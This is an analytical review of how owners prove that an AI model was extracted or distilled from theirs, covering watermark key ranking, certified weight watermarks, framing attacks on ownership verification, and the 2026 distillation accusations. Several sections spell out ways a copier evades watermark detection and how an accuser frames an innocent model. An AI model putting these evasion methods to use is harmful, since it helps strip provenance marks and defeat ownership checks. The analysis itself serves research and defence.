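An owner can get a p-value without knowing how scores behave for innocent models. The owner draws M + 1 keys, picks one at random as the true key, and watermarks the served model's answers with it. The other M keys are unused decoys. The owner then scores every key by how strongly the suspect's answers match it and ranks the keys by score. The p-value, p, is the true key's rank divided by M + 1. Chen and Du similarly rank a suspect among shadow models.

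The proof that an innocent suspect gets p ≤ α with a probability of at most α takes three steps.

1. An innocent model has had no contact with the true key, so its answers don't depend on which key the owner picked.
2. Once those answers are fixed, so are all M + 1 scores. The true key is equally likely to be any of the M + 1 keys, and therefore equally likely to have any place in the ranking.
3. To get p ≤ α, the true key has to be among the top α · (M + 1) keys. The probability of this is at most α. Ties only raise p, so they count against the owner.

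With 1,000 keys, an owner who allows 5% false alarms needs the true key to rank in the top 50. For 1% it has to rank in the top 10, and for 0.1% it has to rank first. If six decoys score higher than the true key, p is 7/1,000, or 0.7%.

The proof doesn't depend on the suspect's design, training data or accuracy, so it still holds when a rival model does the same task equally well, and the suspect doesn't have to resemble any shadow model. Keys also take much less computation to make than models.

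"Innocent" here means the suspect model has no trace of watermarked text from any source. A low p-value therefore doesn't show that anyone queried the API to build a copy. Anthropic has been watermarking text from new Claude models since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues, and some of that text will end up on public web pages that other companies use for training.

### Watermark Basins

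Chang and colleagues combine this ranking with a more sensitive score. They trained two copies of the same small model, one on watermarked answers and one on unwatermarked answers from the same teacher, then compared how the weights changed. Most of the change was common to both copies and reflected the task. The watermark added a faint change in a different direction that depended on the key. Moving the weights a short way along this direction made the watermark undetectable, while much larger moves along the task direction did not. They call the region of weights where the watermark stays detectable a basin.

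The verifier can't see a suspect's weights through an API, so the test looks for the same direction in the suspect's text.

1. The teacher answers 512 mathematics problems under the true key, and again under each of 999 decoys.
2. A small unwatermarked model, the probe, reads every answer. For each one, the verifier calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. Averaging over a key's answers gives one direction per key.
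3. The suspect answers 1,900 different problems, and the verifier calculates its average direction with the same probe.
4. The verifier removes the 100 directions in which ordinary models differ most from one another, using text from 43 public models. These reflect general features such as the format of an answer.
5. The score for each key is the cosine of the angle between its remaining direction and the suspect's. The rank of the true key gives p.

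Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor. After that, each suspect takes about 1.6 hours.

The main test used 1,200 surrogates for each version of the watermark, spread over 24 kinds of model with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. All of them had learned mathematical reasoning from one DeepSeek model. The versions differ in how many preceding tokens the watermark depends on, and the table gives the share of surrogates caught:

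| Preceding tokens | False-alarm limit | Watermark Basins | Sander and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 5% | 86% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 45% | 1% |

The new test also did well with three other watermarks and three other teachers. It still worked when the copier asked the teacher for less random answers, which nearly defeats the older test.

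Chang and colleagues write that the new test mostly misses surrogates that never learned the task, so a copier could escape detection only by giving up the ability they wanted to copy. Many of the misses fit this description. The smallest models solved under 2% of school mathematics problems, and the test rarely caught them at the 0.1% limit. But surrogates built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the problems, and the test caught only 24% of these surrogates at that limit when the watermark depended on three tokens. For surrogates built on Gemma-2-2B, which learned little, the older test caught 88%, while the new one caught 7% with a one-token watermark.

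### One key and the average over keys

The proof assumes the true key is drawn at random, so its 5% limit applies to the false accusation rate averaged over the keys the owner might have picked. An owner picks one key and may use it to test many suspect models. The share of innocent models flagged with that key can be much higher or lower than 5%.

Suppose that every innocent model writes in a style that matches the same 50 of the 1,000 keys, so those keys always take the top 50 places. At the 5% limit, an owner who drew one of those 50 keys would accuse every innocent model, while an owner who drew any other key would accuse none. The false accusation rate averaged over all keys is still exactly 5%, and the p-value is still valid in the sense of the proof. But an owner uses the same key for every suspect, so testing more suspects doesn't bring that owner's error rate closer to 5%.

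Chang and colleagues measured how far real keys depart from the average. They took the 43 public models at three settings of randomness each, which gave 129 innocent cases, and treated each of the 1,000 keys in turn as the true one. With a limit of 5%, they found these false-alarm rates:

| Preceding tokens | Median key | Highest tenth of keys | Worst key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 9.9% or more | 23.4% |
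| 2 | 4.3% | 9.9% or more | 25.5% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 9.9% or more | 26.2% |

With only 129 cases, the false accusation rate would vary somewhat between keys even if all keys were equally good. Chang and colleagues calculate that the highest rate among 1,000 equally good keys would usually stay below 13.5%. The highest actual rates are nearly twice that, although part of the excess may arise because the 129 cases come from only 43 models. An owner with the worst key who tested 100 innocent suspects could expect to accuse about 26 of them instead of 5.

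Removing the 100 common directions makes the rate of false accusations vary much less from key to key. Without this step, the typical key flagged no innocent models, while the worst 5% of keys each flagged at least 38% of them. The average rate would have been 5% with or without the step, so it couldn't have shown the difference.

An owner can test a key on public models before using it and discard it if it flags too many of them. The decoys must pass the same test to keep the ranking valid. This is again calibration on innocent models, with the usual limits. Even if a key flagged none of the 43 public models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.7% at 95% confidence, assuming that the suspects resemble a random sample of such models. Confirming a 0.1% rate for one particular key would take thousands of innocent models, while the 0.1% average over random keys follows from the proof.

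### Copies that pass

The proof concerns only innocent suspects, so it gives no limit on missed detections. Chang and colleagues show how large these can be. The table gives the share of surrogates caught with a 5% false-alarm limit, under which random accusations would catch about 5%:

| What the copier did | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
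| Trained further on multilingual mathematics | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Trained further on code and science | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderately reworded the answers before training | 33% | 15% | 5% |

Neither further training nor rewording the answers hurts the surrogates' performance much. Further training on code and science made them 1 to 5 percentage points better at school mathematics, though 1 to 4 points worse on a harder set of problems. Surrogates trained on reworded answers solved more than 77% of the school problems, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original answers. A copier can use either method without knowing the key, or even that there is a watermark.

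Detection also depends on other routine choices by the copier. The copiers in the main test used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, with an unusually large matrix size of 512. With a size of 16, which takes less computation, the test caught 16% of surrogates at a 1% limit for the three-token watermark. The test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training answers were watermarked. This makes it weaker against copiers who mix their sources, but it also makes a false accusation less likely for a company whose training data happened to include a few watermarked web pages.

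The owner also has to query a surrogate on the subject it learned. These surrogates had learned mathematics, and when the verifier used ordinary chat instead, the test caught 2% to 11% of them at the 5% limit. The watermark stayed readable after some operations, including light compression and further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers on practice tasks.

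Chang and colleagues argue that further training hides the watermark from the text but leaves it in the weights. As evidence, they report that a test with access to the weights still caught at least 92% of these surrogates at a 5% limit. But that test used the copier's own training answers, which an owner wouldn't have. They concede in their appendix that the result shows the surrogate retains those answers, not that the watermark survives in its weights. When the test used other problems, the detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

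A better score could catch more of these copies, but no test can limit missed detections for every surrogate. Suppose a copier learned so little from the owner that any event a verifier could observe is at most 10 percentage points more likely with this surrogate than with an innocent model. A test that accuses innocent models at most 5% of the time can then accuse this surrogate at most 15% of the time, so it misses the copy at least 85% of the time. This holds for both private examples and keys. Limiting missed detections therefore requires an assumption about how much the copier learned, which CREDIT's query budget doesn't determine.

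## Certificates against changes to a model's weights

An owner can more easily prove a limit on missed detections when the thief has the model's weights, because the stolen model contains the watermark from the start and the thief has to change the weights to remove it. Before CREDIT, a "certified" watermark was one that provably survived every change to the weights up to a stated size.

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, gave what they believed was the first certificate against weight changes of limited distance. The distance between two models of the same design is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If a thief changes one weight by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the new model is a distance of 0.5 from the original. A 2020 method could calculate the smallest change that removes a given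 watermark, but its developers had applied it only to a network with 150 hidden units.

### Noise on the weights

Bansal and colleagues start from an ordinary watermark. The owner prints text over a secret set of pictures and trains the network to give them all one fixed label. The watermark accuracy is the share of these pictures that a model labels as intended.

The certificate has to cover every small change a thief could make, and there are far too many to test. Researchers had already met this problem when protecting classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs, and had solved it with randomized smoothing. Bansal and colleagues apply the same technique to the weights:

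1. Make many copies of the suspect model and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in each copy.
2. Measure the watermark accuracy of each noisy copy.
3. Take the median. This is the smoothed watermark accuracy, which the owner compares with a threshold.

If a thief moves the model's weights by a distance ε, the distribution of its noisy copies shifts by the same amount but still overlaps the original distribution. For Gaussian noise, any property found in at most a share Φ(−ε/σ) of the original model's noisy copies is found in at most half of the altered model's, whichever direction the thief chose. The owner can therefore sort the original model's noisy copies by watermark accuracy and find the accuracy at the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile. The median accuracy of the altered model's noisy copies can't be lower than that value.

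Take σ = 1 and ε = 1. Φ(−1) is about 15.9%, so with 10,000 noisy copies the owner looks up roughly the 1,587th from the bottom, or a slightly lower one to allow for sampling error. In Bansal and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this gave 51%. Any thief who stays within a distance of 1 therefore leaves a smoothed watermark accuracy of at least 51%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the distance grows:

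| Distance | Approximate place among 10,000 copies | Certified watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,743rd | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2,119th | 93% |
| 1.0 | 1,587th | 51% |
| 1.2 | 1,151st | 5% |

A watermark survives this much noise only if the owner trains for it. Bansal and colleagues averaged each training step on the secret pictures over 100 draws of noise at each of 20 rising noise levels. This doubled the computation and lowered the accuracy of their ResNet-18 from 89.3% to 86.0%. With σ = 1.2, the guarantee at a distance of 1 rose from 51% to 98%, and the network's accuracy fell to 84.2%.

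The certificate limits only missed detections. Bansal and colleagues don't prove a limit on false alarms, and instead assume that an innocent model will not label the secret pictures as intended.

### How far a distance of 1 is

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a thief who spreads a change evenly over all of them can move each by only 0.0003 within a distance of 1. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomized smoothing gives no meaningful certificate for large networks under some other measures of change, such as the largest change to any single weight. The paper instead uses mollifier smoothing, whose certified radius doesn't shrink as the number of weights grows.

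Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's weights well beyond a distance of 1. In Bansal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the first pass through the training data moved the weights by 2.9 at a low learning rate and by 19.9 at a higher one, so a thief's fine-tuning would take them outside the certified region within a fraction of a pass.

Bansal and colleagues nevertheless consider the radius substantial, because they found a model only 1.8 away whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%, no better than guessing. They conclude that a certificate for a greater distance would be meaningless. But the fine-tuned models that a thief would want to use lie much further away and remain accurate, so a certificate that covered them would be very useful.

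The watermark often survived outside the certified region, though less reliably. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the smoothed watermark accuracy was still 100%. A verifier without the weights can't add noise to them, so it would have measured an accuracy of 9% to 11%, slightly lower than for a watermark trained without noise. Another form of fine-tuning erased the smoothed watermark in 32 seconds and made the model slightly more accurate, although the unsmoothed watermark survived.

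Distance is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A ResNet normalises the output of each convolutional layer, so a thief can divide the layer's weights by ten, adjust the stored averages to match, and get almost the same answers. This moves the weights far outside the certified region. It also makes the verifier's noise ten times larger relative to the weights, which may make the watermark undetectable unless the verifier first restores the original scale.

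### A vote on every picture

The workshop paper *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) shows why surviving fine-tuning is weak evidence that a watermark is hard to remove. Fine-tuning moved the weights of a watermarked CIFAR-10 model a distance of 15.8, and the model still gave the intended label to 61% of the secret pictures. A search for a change that would erase the watermark without harming the model's accuracy brought that share down to almost zero at a distance of only 2.

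IPCert also adds noise to the weights, but it takes a vote among the noisy copies on each secret picture instead of taking the median of their watermark accuracies. Suppose each noisy copy mislabels a different 20 of 100 secret pictures. The median watermark accuracy is 80%, but about 80% of the copies give each picture its intended label, so the vote is right on all 100.

Each picture has its own certified radius,

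r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that give the winning label, p_B is an upper limit on the share that give the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If 95% of the copies give the winning label and the other 5% all agree on another, r is 1.645σ. The certified matching rate at a distance R is the share of secret pictures on which the intended label wins and r exceeds R. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the rate stayed at 100% up to a distance of 1.25. With the median method, the guarantee fell sharply beyond 0.75.

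The same vote works for a fingerprint, which Bansal and colleagues had not tried. Jiang and colleagues applied it to the decision-boundary fingerprint from *IPGuard* (2019). They set σ to 0.01 because a network that has not trained with noise can't withstand much of it.

This makes the fingerprint's certificate very small. With 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and the confidence level that Jiang and colleagues chose, the formula gives a radius of at most 3.1σ, even if every copy agrees. That is 3.1 for the watermark but only 0.031 for the fingerprint, about 1/500 of the distance that fine-tuning or distillation moved their fingerprinted CIFAR-10 models.

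Jiang and colleagues also tested 50 innocent models, all ResNet-18s with different random starting weights. None matched on more than 15% of the secret pictures. If an owner had fixed a threshold of 50% in advance, these results would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most about 5.8%, but only for innocent models of the same design trained in the same way.

### Image generators

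A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, produces a picture from a written prompt. Owners have usually watermarked these models so that a secret word in the prompt makes the model hide a mark in the picture. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, object that this relies on "faithful" verification, in which the suspect model still produces the mark when given the secret word. *CertDW* had made the same objection to methods for proving who owns a dataset.

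Someone who runs a stolen generator can look for the secret word or damage the watermark. Qi and colleagues used a small language model to look for words that didn't fit their context, and prompts containing the secret words of two earlier watermarks received suspicion scores of about 96%. Small changes to the weights also damaged the watermarks. For one of them, SleeperMark, random changes weakened detection noticeably only when they reached a size of 0.009, but a size of 0.0003 was enough in the most harmful direction.

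Cert-LAS uses ordinary prompts and keeps a classifier secret instead. The classifier is a frozen copy of the original generator. To classify a picture, it adds noise to the picture and checks which caption, "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog", helps it predict the noise better. The owner trains the released generator so that its pictures of cats still look like cats to people, but the secret classifier's output for them is slightly more "dog" than "cat", by 55% to 45%.

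To check a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains its weights, makes many copies with random noise added, and prompts them for pictures of cats. The score is the share of these pictures that the private classifier labels as dogs. The watermarked model scores 100%, and an unwatermarked reference model scores 12.5%.

Fine-tuning changes some layers of a generator much more than others, and Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern across six datasets. They therefore add more noise to the layers that usually change most, while keeping the total amount of noise the same. The certificate measures a change relative to the noise, so a change of 0.02 counts as 2 in a layer with σ = 0.01 and as 1 in a layer with σ = 0.02. Adapting the noise to the layers enlarges the certified radius:

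| Noise, relative to the base level | Radius with equal noise in all layers | Radius with adapted noise | Successful verifications with adapted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.48 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 93.8% |
| 1.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 84.7% |

These radii look similar to those of Bansal and colleagues, but the base noise is 0.01 instead of 1. In a layer with noise of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 is a distance of about 0.015. Cert-LAS protects roughly 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a change of that size spread evenly across them could alter each by only about 0.0000005. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would probably change them by more.

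In experiments, the watermark survived weight changes much larger than the certificate covers. It withstood moderate compression and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. When an attacker tried to erase it by moving the weights by 0.8, about 50 times the certified distance, roughly 67% of verifications succeeded. A second test, which compares the classifier's confidence instead of counting labels, detected the watermark 96.5% of the time.

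Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not hold if the verifier can only send prompts to the suspect model. Cert-LAS therefore protects the owner against a thief who has altered the weights only if the verifier can obtain those weights.

The evidence on false alarms comes from 11 unwatermarked suspects. Nine were fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.3 to 1.5 and scored 10% to 13%. Qi and colleagues expected these to be the hardest to tell apart from the protected model. SDXL, a larger model with a different design, scored 31.2%. The threshold was 42.6%, so the test flagged none of the 11. The threshold is that high only because it allows for uncertainty about the reference model's 12.5%. As the verifier generates more pictures, that allowance shrinks and the threshold falls towards 12.5%, so with enough pictures the test would wrongly flag SDXL.

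### A copy that never had the owner's weights

These certificates don't cover a surrogate, because it starts from different weights. If its architecture also differs from the original model's, the distance between their weights is undefined. If the architecture is the same, the distance is far larger than the 1 or 2 that the certificates cover. PyTorch initializes a ResNet-18 so that each filter has an average squared length of about 1/3. With about 4,800 filters, two networks are about √(2 · 4,800 / 3) ≈ 57 apart before training.

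The smoothed test would probably fail on a surrogate even if the surrogate had learned the watermark. The surrogate's maker has no reason to train it to withstand noise, and noise with σ = 1 would overwhelm the weights of an ordinary network.

None of the three methods' experiments cover this case. Bansal and colleagues tested distillation, as did Jiang and colleagues, but in both tests the thief starts from the stolen weights and uses the answers of the owner's model only to train them further. Bansal and colleagues write that their watermark resists distillation from random weights less well than an earlier method that takes more computation. Qi and colleagues tested fine-tuning, compression and direct attacks on the weights, but not extraction into a new generator.

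The large distance between independent networks also makes the certificates less useful when weights are stolen. A verifier who has both models' weights can compute the distance between them. Even untrained networks are about 57 apart, so if a suspect is within a distance of 1 of the owner's model, the copying is obvious without a watermark. The certificate still helps an owner who doesn't want to show the original weights to the verifier.

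### Whether CREDIT was first

Before Shen and colleagues published CREDIT in February 2026, Bansal and colleagues and Ren and colleagues had certified watermarks against changes to the weights, and IPCert had certified both watermarks and fingerprints. CREDIT's claim that watermarks and fingerprints lack rigorous theoretical guarantees is therefore wrong as a general statement. Neil Gong is an author of both IPCert and CREDIT.

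Their claim to have the first certified verification against *extraction* is narrower and easier to defend. None of the earlier weight certificates covers a surrogate. CertDW, from 2025, doesn't require the suspect's weights to be close to another model's. It certifies that a model was trained on a marked dataset, even if someone slightly alters the pictures used for verification. It therefore doesn't cover a copier who sends their own pictures to an API and never uses the owner's dataset.

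The claim also depends on which errors a certificate must limit. Dataset inference reported p-values for extracted classifiers in 2021, and tests for secret-key watermarks reported them for distilled language models in 2024. Both aimed to limit only false alarms. Shen and colleagues' definition also requires a limit on missed detections, and none of these earlier methods provides one for a model trained from other weights. CREDIT is therefore new in stating a limit on both errors for extraction, and in using a similarity measure that works across architectures.

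Stating such a limit is easier than proving one that an owner can use. CREDIT's theorem assumes that surrogates score above the threshold on average and independent models below it. To check this, an owner would have to build surrogates and independent models and measure their scores. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the thief stayed within a certain distance of the original weights, but a verifier with both sets of weights can check this for a particular suspect.

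## Dishonest owners, dishonest suspects and real accusations

If an owner runs CREDIT with a well-chosen threshold and the suspect model scores far above it, the score is evidence that the two models are more alike than independent models usually are. It doesn't identify which company did the copying, and it means little if the owner picked pictures that favor their claim or the suspect tampered with the embeddings.

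### The direction of copying

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(U;V) = I(V;U), because swapping U and V leaves the ratio p(U,V) / (p(U) · p(V)) unchanged. The KSG formula is also symmetric in the two sets of embeddings. CREDIT adds noise only to the accuser's model, but either company can be the accuser.

Suppose company A releases a bird classifier in March. In April, company B sends it 50,000 pictures and trains a surrogate on the answers. In June, B presents the surrogate as its original model and accuses A of extraction. The score will be high because one model is a copy of the other. It could also be high if both companies had instead trained on the answers of a third company's model.

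A secret key gives better evidence of which model was copied from the other. If B drew a key at random and the answers from A's model fit that key, A's model probably learned from B's watermarked answers. This holds only if B fixed the key before seeing those answers, because otherwise B could have searched for a key that fit them. CREDIT uses no key, so the owner has to rely on dates.

An owner can establish a date with a cryptographic commitment. The owner combines the file of weights with a long random number and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if any part of the file changes. The owner then publishes only the hash, on a public board that records the date. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the file and the random number, and the judge recomputes the hash. A match shows that the owner had exactly this model on that date. The same hash can also cover the test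 pictures, the amount of noise and the constants ρ and η.

In the example, B can't produce a commitment from before A's release in March, so the accusation fails. But a commitment doesn't show that its owner trained the model, and the first company to publish a hash may not have been the first to have the model. If A releases a new version in May and has no dated record of the March one, B's hash from April looks older than A's model. Even a genuine early date only rules out copying in one direction, and the two models may still have a common source.

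### How an accuser can frame an innocent model

Dates also don't help if the accuser rigs the test in advance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, examined 16 verification schemes, 11 of them watermarks and 5 fingerprints, and found that all of them follow the same general procedure. The accuser gives a judge some test inputs, the answers to expect from a copy, and a dated commitment to these and to the accuser's own model. The judge then checks four things:

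1. The accuser's model gives the expected answers.
2. The suspect model gives them too.
3. The commitment matches the model and the test inputs.
4. The commitment is older than any commitment the suspect has made.

A model doesn't have to match on every input, only on a share above a threshold.

The test is weak because the accuser builds the test set and the judge doesn't see how. An honest accuser uses inputs on which only the accuser's model and its copies give a particular wrong answer, but a dishonest one can look for inputs on which nearly every model for the task gives that answer. Such inputs, called transferable adversarial examples, exist because a slightly altered picture that fools one classifier often fools others. The accuser can prepare and date them before the suspect model exists, and the test will then identify an innocent model as a copy.

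Liu and colleagues tried this on six schemes. For CIFAR-10, they trained the accuser's model and the suspect on separate halves of the data and gave them different architectures, so the suspect was innocent. They compared its score with two thresholds. The strict one is the lowest score among known copies, and the middle one is an average over copies and independent models. All values are percentages:

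| Scheme | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdooring | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable fingerprint | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

The blind watermark hides its mark in ordinary-looking pictures. DAWN changes the API's answers to a small share of customers' queries and later uses those queries as the test. The conferrable fingerprint uses wrong answers that the owner selected because copies repeat them and independent models don't. Dataset inference uses a scaled measure of the difference between private and fresh examples as its score.

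The innocent model exceeds the middle threshold under every scheme. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark withstood the attack at the strict threshold, but in their own figures DAWN also withstood it in this test. They set the strict threshold using copies fine-tuned from the accuser's own weights. Surrogates extracted into a new network would probably match less often, which would lower the threshold and make false claims easier.

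Dataset inference performs badly even without a dishonest accuser. Independent models scored as high as 90, while the lowest copy scored 72.8, so the strict threshold is below the middle one. This agrees with the false alarms Szyller and colleagues found when two parties had similar data.

The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about its architecture or training data, but its scores exceeded even the strict threshold for all six schemes. Its dataset inference score was 0 when they ran the test honestly and 99.9 when they rigged it.

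The accuser's model doesn't have to be as accurate as the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could incriminate a suspect whose model was 86.3% accurate, at the middle threshold of every scheme. However, Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser has data of the same kind as the suspect's training data, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to frame.

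### What a judge can do about it

The judge could ask for a cryptographic proof that the accuser built the test set correctly. For a watermark, this doesn't help, because the accuser can choose rigged pictures before the steps the proof covers. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the whole model, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

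The judge can make a better check by training some independent models and running the accuser's test on them. If the test flags them all as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who can bring many disputes might learn enough about the judge's models to get around them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them costly. The check also depends on the dated commitment. Without one, an accuser can query the suspect first and prepare inputs that fool only that model, so the test won't flag the judge's models. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

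The judge could also generate the test inputs. For many watermarks, the judge would then have to take part every time an owner releases a model, even if no dispute follows. For a fingerprint, the judge is needed only once there is a dispute, because the owner can commit to the model alone and leave the test inputs until later. This doesn't work for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand, or for DAWN, whose test inputs come from customers. DAWN's customers could sign their queries to prevent changes, but an accuser could still collude with a customer.

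Suspects can try to protect themselves by training their models on altered pictures. In a test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the innocent model's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues say it increases training time by 3 to 30 times. The reduced match rate is still above Backdooring's middle threshold of 29.0%, so the innocent company would still lose the case.

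### Choosing the pictures and running the models

CREDIT compares embeddings instead of wrong answers, so these rigged inputs don't directly apply to it. But its Definition 2.1 takes the verification set and both models as given, and an accuser who controls them can raise the score of an innocent model.

The choice of test pictures alone can greatly change how much information two models share. A rival's accurate CIFAR-10 classifier shares at least 1.77 nats with the defended model on ordinary test pictures. If the owner first sends many pictures to the rival's public API and keeps only those on which the two models agree, with equal numbers from each class, there is no disagreement left to subtract in Fano's inequality. The models then share at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, which is about what Shen and colleagues measured for a real surrogate. A suspect who chose the pictures could pick only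 horses. The class would then provide almost no information, and even a surrogate would probably score much lower.

So the judge should draw the pictures at random from a collection that neither party assembled, after both parties have committed to their models. CREDIT allows this because the owner doesn't have to train the model on the verification set.

The judge should also run the defended model and draw its noise. If the owner ran it privately and had already seen the suspect's embeddings, the owner could add noise to those embeddings and claim that they came from the original model. To prevent this, the owner has to give the judge the weights, and the judge has to check them against the hash. A company suing a competitor may hesitate to share such a valuable file.

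Liu and colleagues say that a judge must set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. CREDIT's threshold τ varies between owners because it depends on each owner's noise, query budget and constants. A judge could require every owner to commit to these values in advance, and could check τ against independent models for the task.

### Embeddings from an unwilling suspect

Most of the schemes that Liu and colleagues examined need only API access to the suspect model, and its operator doesn't have to know about the test. CREDIT needs the model's embeddings, so the operator will know and can refuse. An operator who agrees can still send false embeddings. Shuffling the real ones would achieve little, but sending embeddings from an unrelated public network would make a surrogate look independently trained.

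An operator can also change the model without changing its answers. For example, the operator of a ten-class classifier could add a layer that keeps only the predicted class. If the verifier reads embeddings from that layer, the mutual information can't exceed ln 10, however closely the earlier layers resemble the original. Someone with access to the weights can examine the earlier layers instead.

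A court or an independent auditor would therefore have to obtain the weights, not just a list of embeddings. The auditor would also have to confirm that the weights belong to the product in dispute, for example by sending the same inputs to the public service and the submitted model. Ideally, the auditor would record the service's answers before the operator learned of the dispute, because an operator with warning could replace a surrogate with another model.

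Some suspect products may not contain a surrogate. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic found that queries to Kimi, a family of language models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had been routed to Anthropic's model, Claude. A test run through such a service could find a perfect match because Claude was generating the answers. That would be evidence of unauthorised use, but not of extraction. Only access to Kimi's weights would settle whether Kimi had learned from Claude.

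### The accusations of February 2026

The developers who made public accusations in 2026 relied instead on records of who had queried their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to the company |
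|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a query, such as the time and the account it came from. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic inferred the purpose of the queries from their pattern. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, it looks more like training data collection than ordinary use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

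Anthropic cites no test of the resulting models. The records may well be good evidence that people at these companies collected Claude's answers, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published them. The records are weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. To support that claim, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the collected answers.

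Other developers made similar complaints that month. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI told US lawmakers about suspicious activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

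### The government advisory and its dates

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusations official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

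The agencies name particular teacher and student models, which Anthropic did not do in February. For example, they write that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2. In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, they don't explain how they know the data went into those models, and they cite no test of the models. They may have intelligence they can't publish, but then the reader has to take the link on trust.

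Some of the dates don't fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of R1 or V3, but not for the original R1. The mismatch may be due to careless drafting. In a court case, the accuser would have to state which version of the suspect model learned from which version of the original, and when.

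The agencies also list several of the same teacher models for different companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both supposedly trained their models on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. If so, their models may resemble each other for that reason alone, and a symmetric score could make it look as though one had copied the other.

### The autumn statements

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, of 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. OpenAI saw the first activity in early July and calls it "consistent with adversarial distillation". The wording is suitably cautious, because logs can show an attempt to extract reasoning but not what anyone later did with it.

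Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This figure can include only harvesting that Anthropic recognises or can estimate. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its safety system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That rate is for a filter on Claude's traffic and is different from the chance of wrongly accusing a company of having trained a copy, which CREDIT's γ₁ is meant to limit.

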